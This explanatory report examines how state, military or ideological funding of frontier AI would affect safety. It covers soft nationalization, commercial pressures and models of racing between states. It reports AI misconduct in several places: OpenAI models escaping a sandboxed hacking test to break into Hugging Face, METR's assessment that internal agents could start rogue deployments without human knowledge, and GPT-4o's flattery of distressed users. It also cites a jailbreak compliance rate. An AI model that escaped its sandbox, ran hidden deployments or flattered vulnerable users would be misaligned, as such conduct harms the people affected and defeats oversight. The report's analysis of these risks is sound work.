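# How State and Ideological Funding Would Change the Safety of Frontier AI

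## What would it mean for states or believers to pay for frontier AI?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its day, and the term also covers the work of building it. General-purpose systems write text and computer code, analyse images and handle many other tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. A few companies build the leading systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and most of the money has come from investors and paying customers. Governments have begun to buy and test these systems, and some politicians and writers want governments to become owners too. Funding matters for safety because whoever pays for a laboratory can usually influence what it builds, how much time it spends on testing and what it tells outsiders.

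The payer matters more in AI than in many other sciences because of scaling, which means making AI systems more capable by spending more on computing power, data and research. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two uses for the extra computing power, which are training larger models and letting a finished model do more computation before it answers. Training has a huge upfront cost, while the additional computation adds a cost each time someone asks a hard question. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it.

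Bengio and colleagues sort the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as upheaval in the labour market. They count loss of control as a malfunction, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This definition doesn't specify whose intentions count, so a model that faithfully carries out a general's orders is aligned in this sense, whether or not the orders are good.

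In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues note that most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to write some of them into law. Developers can keep up voluntary measures only as long as their funders allow it.

Classification is the legal marking of information as secret, which limits who may see it and makes disclosure punishable. A security clearance is a government's permission to see classified information, and the government can withdraw it. An employee who leaks a company's secrets usually risks being fired and sued, while someone who leaks classified information risks prison.

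### What each payer wants in return

Commercial investors want a profit fairly soon. In February 2026, after a sell-off by nervous investors had cut nearly $1 trillion from the value of software and services stocks, Fortune (2026) reported analyst Gil Luria's view that shareholders in the big technology companies wanted returns, not added investment. Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, once a newer model appears, so its owner has little time to earn the money back.

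A frontier AI programme is state-funded if a government is its main funder, even if a private company does all the work. A state does not need sales, and may instead want a military or intelligence advantage, assured access in a crisis, a way to keep the technology from a rival, or simply a public service. Schneier and Sanders mention public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, though none of them works at the frontier. Militaries are the most demanding state funders, because they want to decide how they use what they buy. In early 2026 the Pentagon objected when Anthropic refused to let its model Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats this as a dispute over who may draw the line between safe use and strategically necessary use.

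Some founders and backers pay for AI because they believe in the goal. They may think that advanced AI will do enormous good, or that it will arrive anyway and careful people should build it first. A conviction-funded lab is one whose backers keep paying for such reasons without needing revenue soon. Investors have already backed labs with no product to sell. Schneier and Sanders write that OpenAI and Anthropic both started from such a belief. Their founders feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI, and declared that their own labs would develop it in humanity's interest. Schneier and Sanders argue that market incentives then overrode this aim at both labs, but they name no particular safety decision as evidence. OpenAI, at least, has clearly changed who pays for it, since it began as a non-profit and investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026. If a state or a group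 of believers took over its funding, that would be the second such change.

Real funders mix these motives. A founder who holds most of a company's votes can spend its advertising profits on a cause they believe in, and a government can buy shares hoping for a dividend.

### From customer to owner

Most forms of state involvement stop well short of taking over a company. Soft nationalization is a process in which a government gains control over private labs one instrument at a time, without fully owning them. The instruments range from ordinary contracts to board seats, and at some point it becomes hard to tell whether the government is regulating a company or running it.

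A funder can be a **customer**, paying the lab through procurement contracts. Anthropic had put Claude into classified government systems before its dispute with the Pentagon. The Cairo Review also cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, was using Anthropic's more powerful Mythos model to help find weaknesses in Chinese networks. A customer can ask for changes and can take its business elsewhere. How much the threat of leaving matters depends on the customer's share of the lab's revenue.

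**Tester.** Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, requires agencies to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, but giving access may be less voluntary in practice. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access. Because the process is classified, agencies choose how much of the results to share with developers and researchers.

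**Part-owner.** The US government has already bought 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, and in June 2026 Trump spoke warmly of a similar "partnership" with AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A month later, *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) described early talks on a plan for the leading American AI companies to place 5% of their shares in a government vehicle. OpenAI's portion would be worth about $42.6 billion. The plan is modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. A deal of that size would probably need an act of Congress. The government would not pay for its stake, since the companies would hand the shares over. If it owed its citizens a dividend from AI, it would have the same interest in profit as any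 other shareholder.

**Director.** A state can also give orders to a company it does not own. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of others. The blogger jhallard writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to force changes to Anthropic's terms of service, then designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to jhallard, nobody has made clear how the act could have applied. President Biden had used the act more mildly in 2023, to make developers of powerful models report their safety-test results. A state can also direct a company informally. NBC Palm Springs reported that a source told CNN the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT 5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners.

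China's government relies heavily on this kind of direction. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering", in which officials shape what private labs do through model registration, procurement, access to computing power and party channels. With these tools, officials rarely need to seize a company, and a seizure might drive away the engineers who make the lab valuable.

Full government ownership of frontier AI companies in the United States would almost certainly require legislation. Schneier and Sanders describe how this could work if the stock market rejected OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company's research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress and staffed by researchers on civil-service pay, and the data centres would run like water or power utilities. Some proposals go further, to a national project, which is a single frontier AI programme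 under direct government control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led allied version that could eventually absorb the private developers.

These degrees measure control, and whoever controls a lab need not be the one funding it. During 2026 the US government tested models, delayed launches and threatened a developer while investors kept funding that developer. A government could also fund a lab through grants and let its managers run it.

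A government has solid reasons to stop short of ownership. The Cairo Review lists unsettled questions of compensation, liability, antitrust and constitutional law, and notes that the labs are closely tied to cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer platforms. American officials also tend to credit private competition for their country's lead. Contracts and rules may get a government most of what it wants for much less money and trouble.

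All of these reasons assume that investors are still paying, and most of them look weaker if investors stop. A lab whose value has collapsed is cheap to buy, there is less private competition to protect, and a rule binds a company only while somebody keeps the company running. So a forecast of soft nationalization that holds up well in the conditions of 2026 probably understates how far a state would go if commercial money ran out. A government convinced that AI would decide the balance of power might push past the legal obstacles sooner, even while investors were still paying.

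### Who pays in December 2026

Commercial money still dominates frontier AI funding. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, leases, equipment and energy, according to a Bloomberg count reported on October 30 in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion. The total includes $1.3 trillion in leases that have yet to begin, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders.

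The headline number counts promises of future payment, which each company reports differently, and some of the money will go on things other than data centres. A similar tally in July came to about $2.4 trillion but left out Oracle, so not all of the rise since then is new. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports a second figure, from Morgan Stanley, of about $3 trillion. It covers only off-balance-sheet commitments at seven companies, including Nvidia. The two totals share some companies, so they should not be added together.

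Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft since 2023 at $1.1 trillion, with another $745 billion expected for 2026. Stanciuc reports that the build-out has pushed even Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their operations bring in less cash than they spend on investment.

Public research budgets are small beside these sums. Schneier and Sanders put the entire research and development portfolio that Congress manages at $200 billion, and the four companies' expected capital spending for 2026 is more than three and a half times as large. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since many of the companies' data centres serve ordinary cloud customers and have little to do with training frontier models. Even so, a government that became the main funder would have to find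 money far beyond its usual research budgets or run a smaller programme. Schneier and Sanders would choose the smaller programme, with fewer rival training runs and a limit set by public benefit. Private believers would have more difficulty, because very few fortunes could cover such costs for more than a year or two.

### The question and the evidence for it

Suppose that commercial returns no longer justify the cost of frontier AI, but states, militaries or committed founders pay enough to keep capabilities advancing anyway. Would serious misuse, accidents and loss of control become more or less likely than if investors had kept paying? And which levers would still work? A lever is a way for outsiders to change what a developer does about safety, such as a customer's threat to leave, a lawsuit or a regulator's fine.

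The effect of state or ideological funding on safety depends on what would happen without it. If commercial funding would have advanced the frontier at the same speed, a change of funder could help or harm, and most of the interesting disagreements are about which. If the frontier would have stalled for lack of funding, state money produces dangerous capabilities that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Either comparison can be right, depending on the decision at hand, but an argument goes wrong when it starts with the first and ends with the second.

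No government has yet been the main funder of a frontier lab, so the evidence is indirect. The closest evidence comes from partial cases like the Anthropic quarrel and the testing order, which involve real labs and current models, but those labs had other sources of income. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and still have customers, while a lab that depended on Pentagon money might not have dared. In earlier secret programmes, above all the wartime project that built the atomic bomb, the state did pay for everything. But historians know these programmes largely through what governments later chose to declassify, and the technology differed in important ways, such as that an AI model, unlike a bomb, can be stolen by copying a file.

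Statutes and contracts are easier to read. They establish which rules apply to a company, contractor or agency, but the existence of a legal power is weak evidence that officials will use it. Theorists have also built mathematical models of how rivalry between developers could lead each side to be less cautious. The results depend heavily on assumptions about how much safety work slows a developer down, which nobody has measured well for frontier AI.

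## Does the need to earn money make AI labs safer or less safe?

A lab that depends on sales and investment has to keep its customers, keep up with its rivals and persuade shareholders to invest more. In 2025 and 2026, these needs led labs to fix some faults within days and leave others unfixed for months.

### What users and customers catch

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively, a fault researchers call sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI released the update. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday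 users' complaints had made the fault obvious, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version. The company concluded that ordinary use reveals subtle faults that its own tests miss.

Public complaint worked much less well on a less obvious version of the same fault. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also too flattering. OpenAI did not replace it with a less validating model until August. Their newspaper, The New York Times, found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. That count can't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. Long private conversations produce few of the comic screenshots that led OpenAI to withdraw the April update, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations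 for signs of distress.

Business customers build their work on a model, so they notice when it gets worse. Between March 4 and April 16, 2026, Anthropic made three changes that damaged Claude Code, its tool for programmers. One cut the model's default reasoning effort, another had a bug that made the model discard its reasoning mid-session, and the last capped how much it could write between steps. Executives first attributed the complaints to deliberate changes the company had announced (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and OpenAI had a popular rival product they could switch to. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by April 20, and three days later it published a technical account and reset every subscriber's usage limits.

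The customers were reacting to what they could see. Nolan also cites the security firm Veracode, which found that Anthropic's newest model introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The rate was 50% and 51% for two earlier Claude models, and around 30% for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's annualised revenue had nevertheless more than tripled since the end of 2025, to $30 billion. Customers may have had good reasons to accept the flaws, or may not have known about them. Any damage from a hidden security flaw comes later, and by then few people will trace it back to the model.

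Listing on the stock market should make a lab more careful about what it claims for its safety work, but it is a weak check on danger to anyone other than investors. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed on June 2, 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing, and OpenAI was reportedly considering one too. A company that lists in the United States has to describe the risks that could seriously damage its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. The regulator sees a confidential draft first, but the company must publish the document before it sells any shares. The document is written for people deciding whether to buy shares, so it would cover the risk of a model helping someone make a pathogen as a source of lawsuits and lost sales. Companies also tend to list every risk their lawyers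 can think of, so readers learn little from the list about what the company is doing to reduce any of them.

A lab can lose whole markets over a scandal. In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was generating sexualised images of real women and children. Channels TV (2026) reported that several countries blocked Grok or opened investigations, and that Musk's social network X announced restrictions on January 14. These included a geographical block that covered only certain jurisdictions. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes the restrictions as a way to rein in Grok's "Spicy Mode", so xAI had offered something close to these images as a feature before the scandal. Governments applied the pressure, but a block hurts a company only if it has users in that country.

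### Products tuned to bring people back

The April 2025 update also shows how wanting customers can create a fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this had probably helped make the model more agreeable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, add that how often people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. The flattering version did better on that measure. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to it before launch but was overruled.

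How often people return to a product is a poor guide to whether it is good for them. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more. Even so, a company that rewards its staff for increasing use will get more of the heavy use associated with the worst outcomes. OpenAI replies that people return to a product because it is useful.

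In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as its standard model with GPT-5, which was safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Around the same time Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that customers would again be able to choose a friendlier personality.

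### Less time to test and less room to stop

Some outside testers complained in July 2026 that they were getting days to test a new model, when they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-release access ranging from none to more than 20 business days. Longer access lets testers design new experiments and repeat doubtful ones, but it takes up the developer's staff time and can disrupt its release schedule.

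*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects published testing times. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some of the entries by hand. In the table below, METR is a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
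| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing periods of about a week are common in this list. The times don't fall steadily, and many developers publish none, so the list isn't enough to confirm that testing has become shorter. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for dangerous behaviour, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken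 too long to develop.

A commercial lab might resist a longer testing period because it shortens the time the lab has to sell a model before a competitor overtakes it. Suppose a model earns most of its money in the six months before a rival releases a better one. If the rival's release date is fixed, four extra weeks of testing would take up about 15% of that time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that developers give testers access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them and are badly placed to ask for more time.

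Labs have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual document on how it had tested the model, and put out a six-page version three weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers called this a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by outside testers, so the tests may well have taken place on time. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026 is more worrying. According to the forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, OpenAI published a safety report only for a sister model, and there were no known safety tests on Pro itself.

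Investors also dislike delay. When the US government began to influence release dates in June 2026, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called it "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), because investors may value a lab less if it can't choose when to sell its best product. This is one investor's view, and it concerns government-imposed delays. But according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their own earlier commitments to pause at specified danger levels.

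On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Labs also have an incentive to believe this, because it shifts responsibility to others.

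Three weeks later OpenAI did slow down alone. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It did this while preparing for a stock-market listing. Anthropic, which was also preparing to list, had said days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

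A lab under commercial pressure can still pause. But OpenAI's pause lasted only two weeks, and it came after the company's own models had broken into another company, which made the danger unusually hard to dismiss. It is much less clear that a lab would stop for months because of a worrying test result when nobody had been hurt.

### When the strongest models stay inside the lab

Customers can complain only about models they can use, and labs use their strongest models internally, for programming and AI research, before anyone can buy them. Apollo Research's 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* warned that this practice creates two dangers. A misaligned model could escape control while helping to build its successors, and a company could gather great power unnoticed because outsiders would not know what its systems could do.

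The break-in that preceded OpenAI's pause happened during an internal test. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The models got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models and data, looking for help with the test. One of the models was already on sale, and another, more capable one was not. Hugging Face had described the attack publicly the week before OpenAI identified itself as the source on July 21. Testing before release could not have prevented the accident, because it happened during such a test. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued that public release was no longer the important barrier, since a capable misaligned model would do harm during training or internal testing.

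Earlier that year METR had examined whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it withstand serious countermeasures. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and much private information, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

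Keeping a model internal does remove some dangers. Criminals can't easily misuse a model they can't reach, and nobody has a commercial reason to make an internal research tool flatter its users. But a lab that never releases its best model loses hundreds of millions of users who might notice something odd. It also loses the scrutiny that comes with a release. Releases cause hurry, but they are also when outside testers usually get access and when the public expects a safety report. METR tried to get around this by assessing whole companies, aiming to repeat the assessments periodically whether or not the companies launch anything. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded to build superintelligence before selling any product, began without public releases, and a secret state-funded programme would probably never make any.

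### Which pressures bear on catastrophe

Customers are good at getting companies to fix faults that happen often and hurt them, such as flattery, forgetful coding tools and offensive images. Some everyday faults can be deadly. But customers may have nothing to complain about before a catastrophe, and most of its victims may never have bought the product. The company also can't lose more than it is worth, so a disaster that did ten times that much damage would cost its shareholders no more than one that just bankrupted it.

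The market helps a little with catastrophic risk, mostly indirectly. Sycophancy in ChatGPT gave researchers a public example of training that rewarded the wrong behaviour, and a similar mistake in a far more capable model could be very serious. Competition for staff may matter more, because researchers understand dangers that customers never see and can take their skills to a rival. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI by August 2026, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause.

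Pressure for speed directly increases catastrophic risk, because it leaves less time to look for dangerous capabilities and makes it harder to stop at any stage, including before a model leaves the lab. Removing commercial pressure would therefore probably make products worse in ordinary ways but give a lab more time to deal with the gravest dangers, provided its new funder were patient. A government afraid of falling behind could set deadlines as tight as any investor's, and if it ran the only frontier programme in the country, researchers who objected would have no rival lab to join.

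## Does a race between states lead developers to accept more risk?

Fear of falling behind can make even a careful developer hurry. To work out how much safety developers give up by hurrying, researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) credit it as the first formal account of a race to the bottom in the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

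### How the model works

The teams in the race could be companies or countries. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster, however careful the losers were.

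A team's enmity towards its rivals, e, determines how much it minds losing. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by going just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will therefore overtake if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So the most safety the leader can afford is

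s = Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

This is the equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, which gives these results:

| Leader's gap | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Doubling the enmity halves the level of safety the leader can maintain, and then doubling the gap restores it. The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows what values a six-month lead or a trade war would have on these scales. The model also assumes that dropping every precaution adds exactly one unit of capability. If safety work takes little time, real gaps are large on this scale and the leader can be careful.

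### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the risk rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, or even about their own. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals the gap between the two. That gap averages only a third, so the average chance of disaster rises to about 67%.

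*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that this result depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. When capabilities are revealed, some states discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and drop most of their precautions. In the paper's model, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. The race in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model is as decisive as possible, because the highest score always wins.

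An AI race would be highly decisive if the leader could use its AI to build better AI before anyone caught up, and much less decisive if rivals could copy or steal the leading model within months. A state may also put too much into speed if it overestimates its rival, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project, although Germany was never close to having one.

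### States that can choose to pause

In the 2016 model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption, because human extinction would be far worse for a state than coming second. They also simplify each state's choice to pausing or racing, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it races and wins. They measure the harm from losing control of the AI against the value of a safe win, which they set at 1.

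Their formulas give three outcomes for two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race, if the states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. If a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, both race. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, a state pauses only if it expects its rival to pause. Most people would put extinction above 8.9, but a leader who thinks of loss of control as an expensive accident might put it below 1.6.

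*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds a similar split with a different model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Suppose a cautious country has a 30% chance of reaching AGI before an accelerating rival, and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance from 50% to 70%, which is worth 2. If the shared damage from a rushed AGI is less than 2, both countries accelerate, although both would do better if neither did. If the damage is more than 2, it is also stable for both to stay cautious. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate, whatever the damage, because the rival will cause it anyway.

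### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against such a race while accepting the two premises of the case for it. These are that superintelligence would give whoever builds it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

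Katzke and Futerman argue that if both premises hold, the race endangers whoever enters it. A rival that expects to lose has reason to attack data centres before the project is finished. Good security makes an attack more likely, since a rival that can't steal the technology can only use force. If nobody attacks, the winner has to control a system that it built in a hurry and that is stronger than any army. Such a decisive advantage probably also requires capabilities to advance very fast, leaving little time to develop methods of control. Even if the winner can control the system, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democracy.

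Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their example payoffs don't fit this description unless two of the numbers are swapped. With that correction, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same, so even imperfect verification might be enough. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff for mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, the state would need to be more than 50% confident.

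They also show how a rational state can end up racing. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build superintelligence because that is the smaller risk.

The premise that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage is open to doubt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon argues that nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If Fearon is right,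 the argument for a desperate race is much weaker, and preventive war is much less likely. But a government could still rush to gain smaller advantages, such as better cyberweapons. Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't cover that case, and they themselves distinguish seeking a general technological lead from racing to superintelligence.

The premise that states are well informed looks weaker still. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research. Such disbelief would make war less likely, but it would also make governments careless about control. The trap argument will persuade only leaders who believe superintelligence is both valuable and dangerous. A leader who sees only the value will race unless convinced of the danger.

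### Would a large lead buy time for caution?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the opposite case. It calls for the United States and its allies to tighten controls on chip exports and stop Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models, to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that in a close race, companies would release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese labs are less careful. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

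The 2016 formula supports the basic point, because a larger gap lets the leader be safer. But enmity raises the risk in the formula, and export controls meant to hold a country back could well increase enmity. If the gap doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 while enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster stays at 50%.

A large lead can also make the follower more reckless. Suppose that in Roussel and colleagues' model the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and the harm from losing control is set at 2. The leader then pauses even if its rival races. The follower races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader's caution would therefore make a less careful winner more likely, unless the leader can take precautions without slowing down much.

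Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a good case that the United States can adopt safety rules without losing its lead. It estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates ask for would affect the race by only about 1 or 2%, while America has a tenfold advantage in computing power. By that estimate, the United States already has time to be cautious, but American labs don't use it. They have been months ahead of China's labs and have still given some outside testers only days, because their nearest rivals are other American labs. A national lead therefore does little for safety while companies within the country are racing each other.

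### Who talks about a race, and is China in it?

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between nations that one side must win. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how US worries about misuse in 2021 and 2022 shifted from general ones to China in particular. In October 2022 the US government imposed sweeping export controls.

By 2026 this framing was common among top American politicians and business leaders. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who wants policies that speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI "then nothing else would matter", which, taken literally, is an enmity of 1 (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China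 pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports similar alarm from a senator and the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model*, the Pentagon's AI strategy is based on the assumption that whoever learns and deploys fastest will win.

Talk of a race has coincided with fewer safety rules. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, note that one of Trump's first acts in office was to rescind President Biden's basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies. Six months later the White House published "Winning the Race", a plan to remove barriers to innovation. The administration might have cut the rules anyway, so this doesn't show that the race framing caused the deregulation. The same administration set up classified testing of frontier models in June 2026,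 so race framing can coexist with some caution, at least about cyberattacks.

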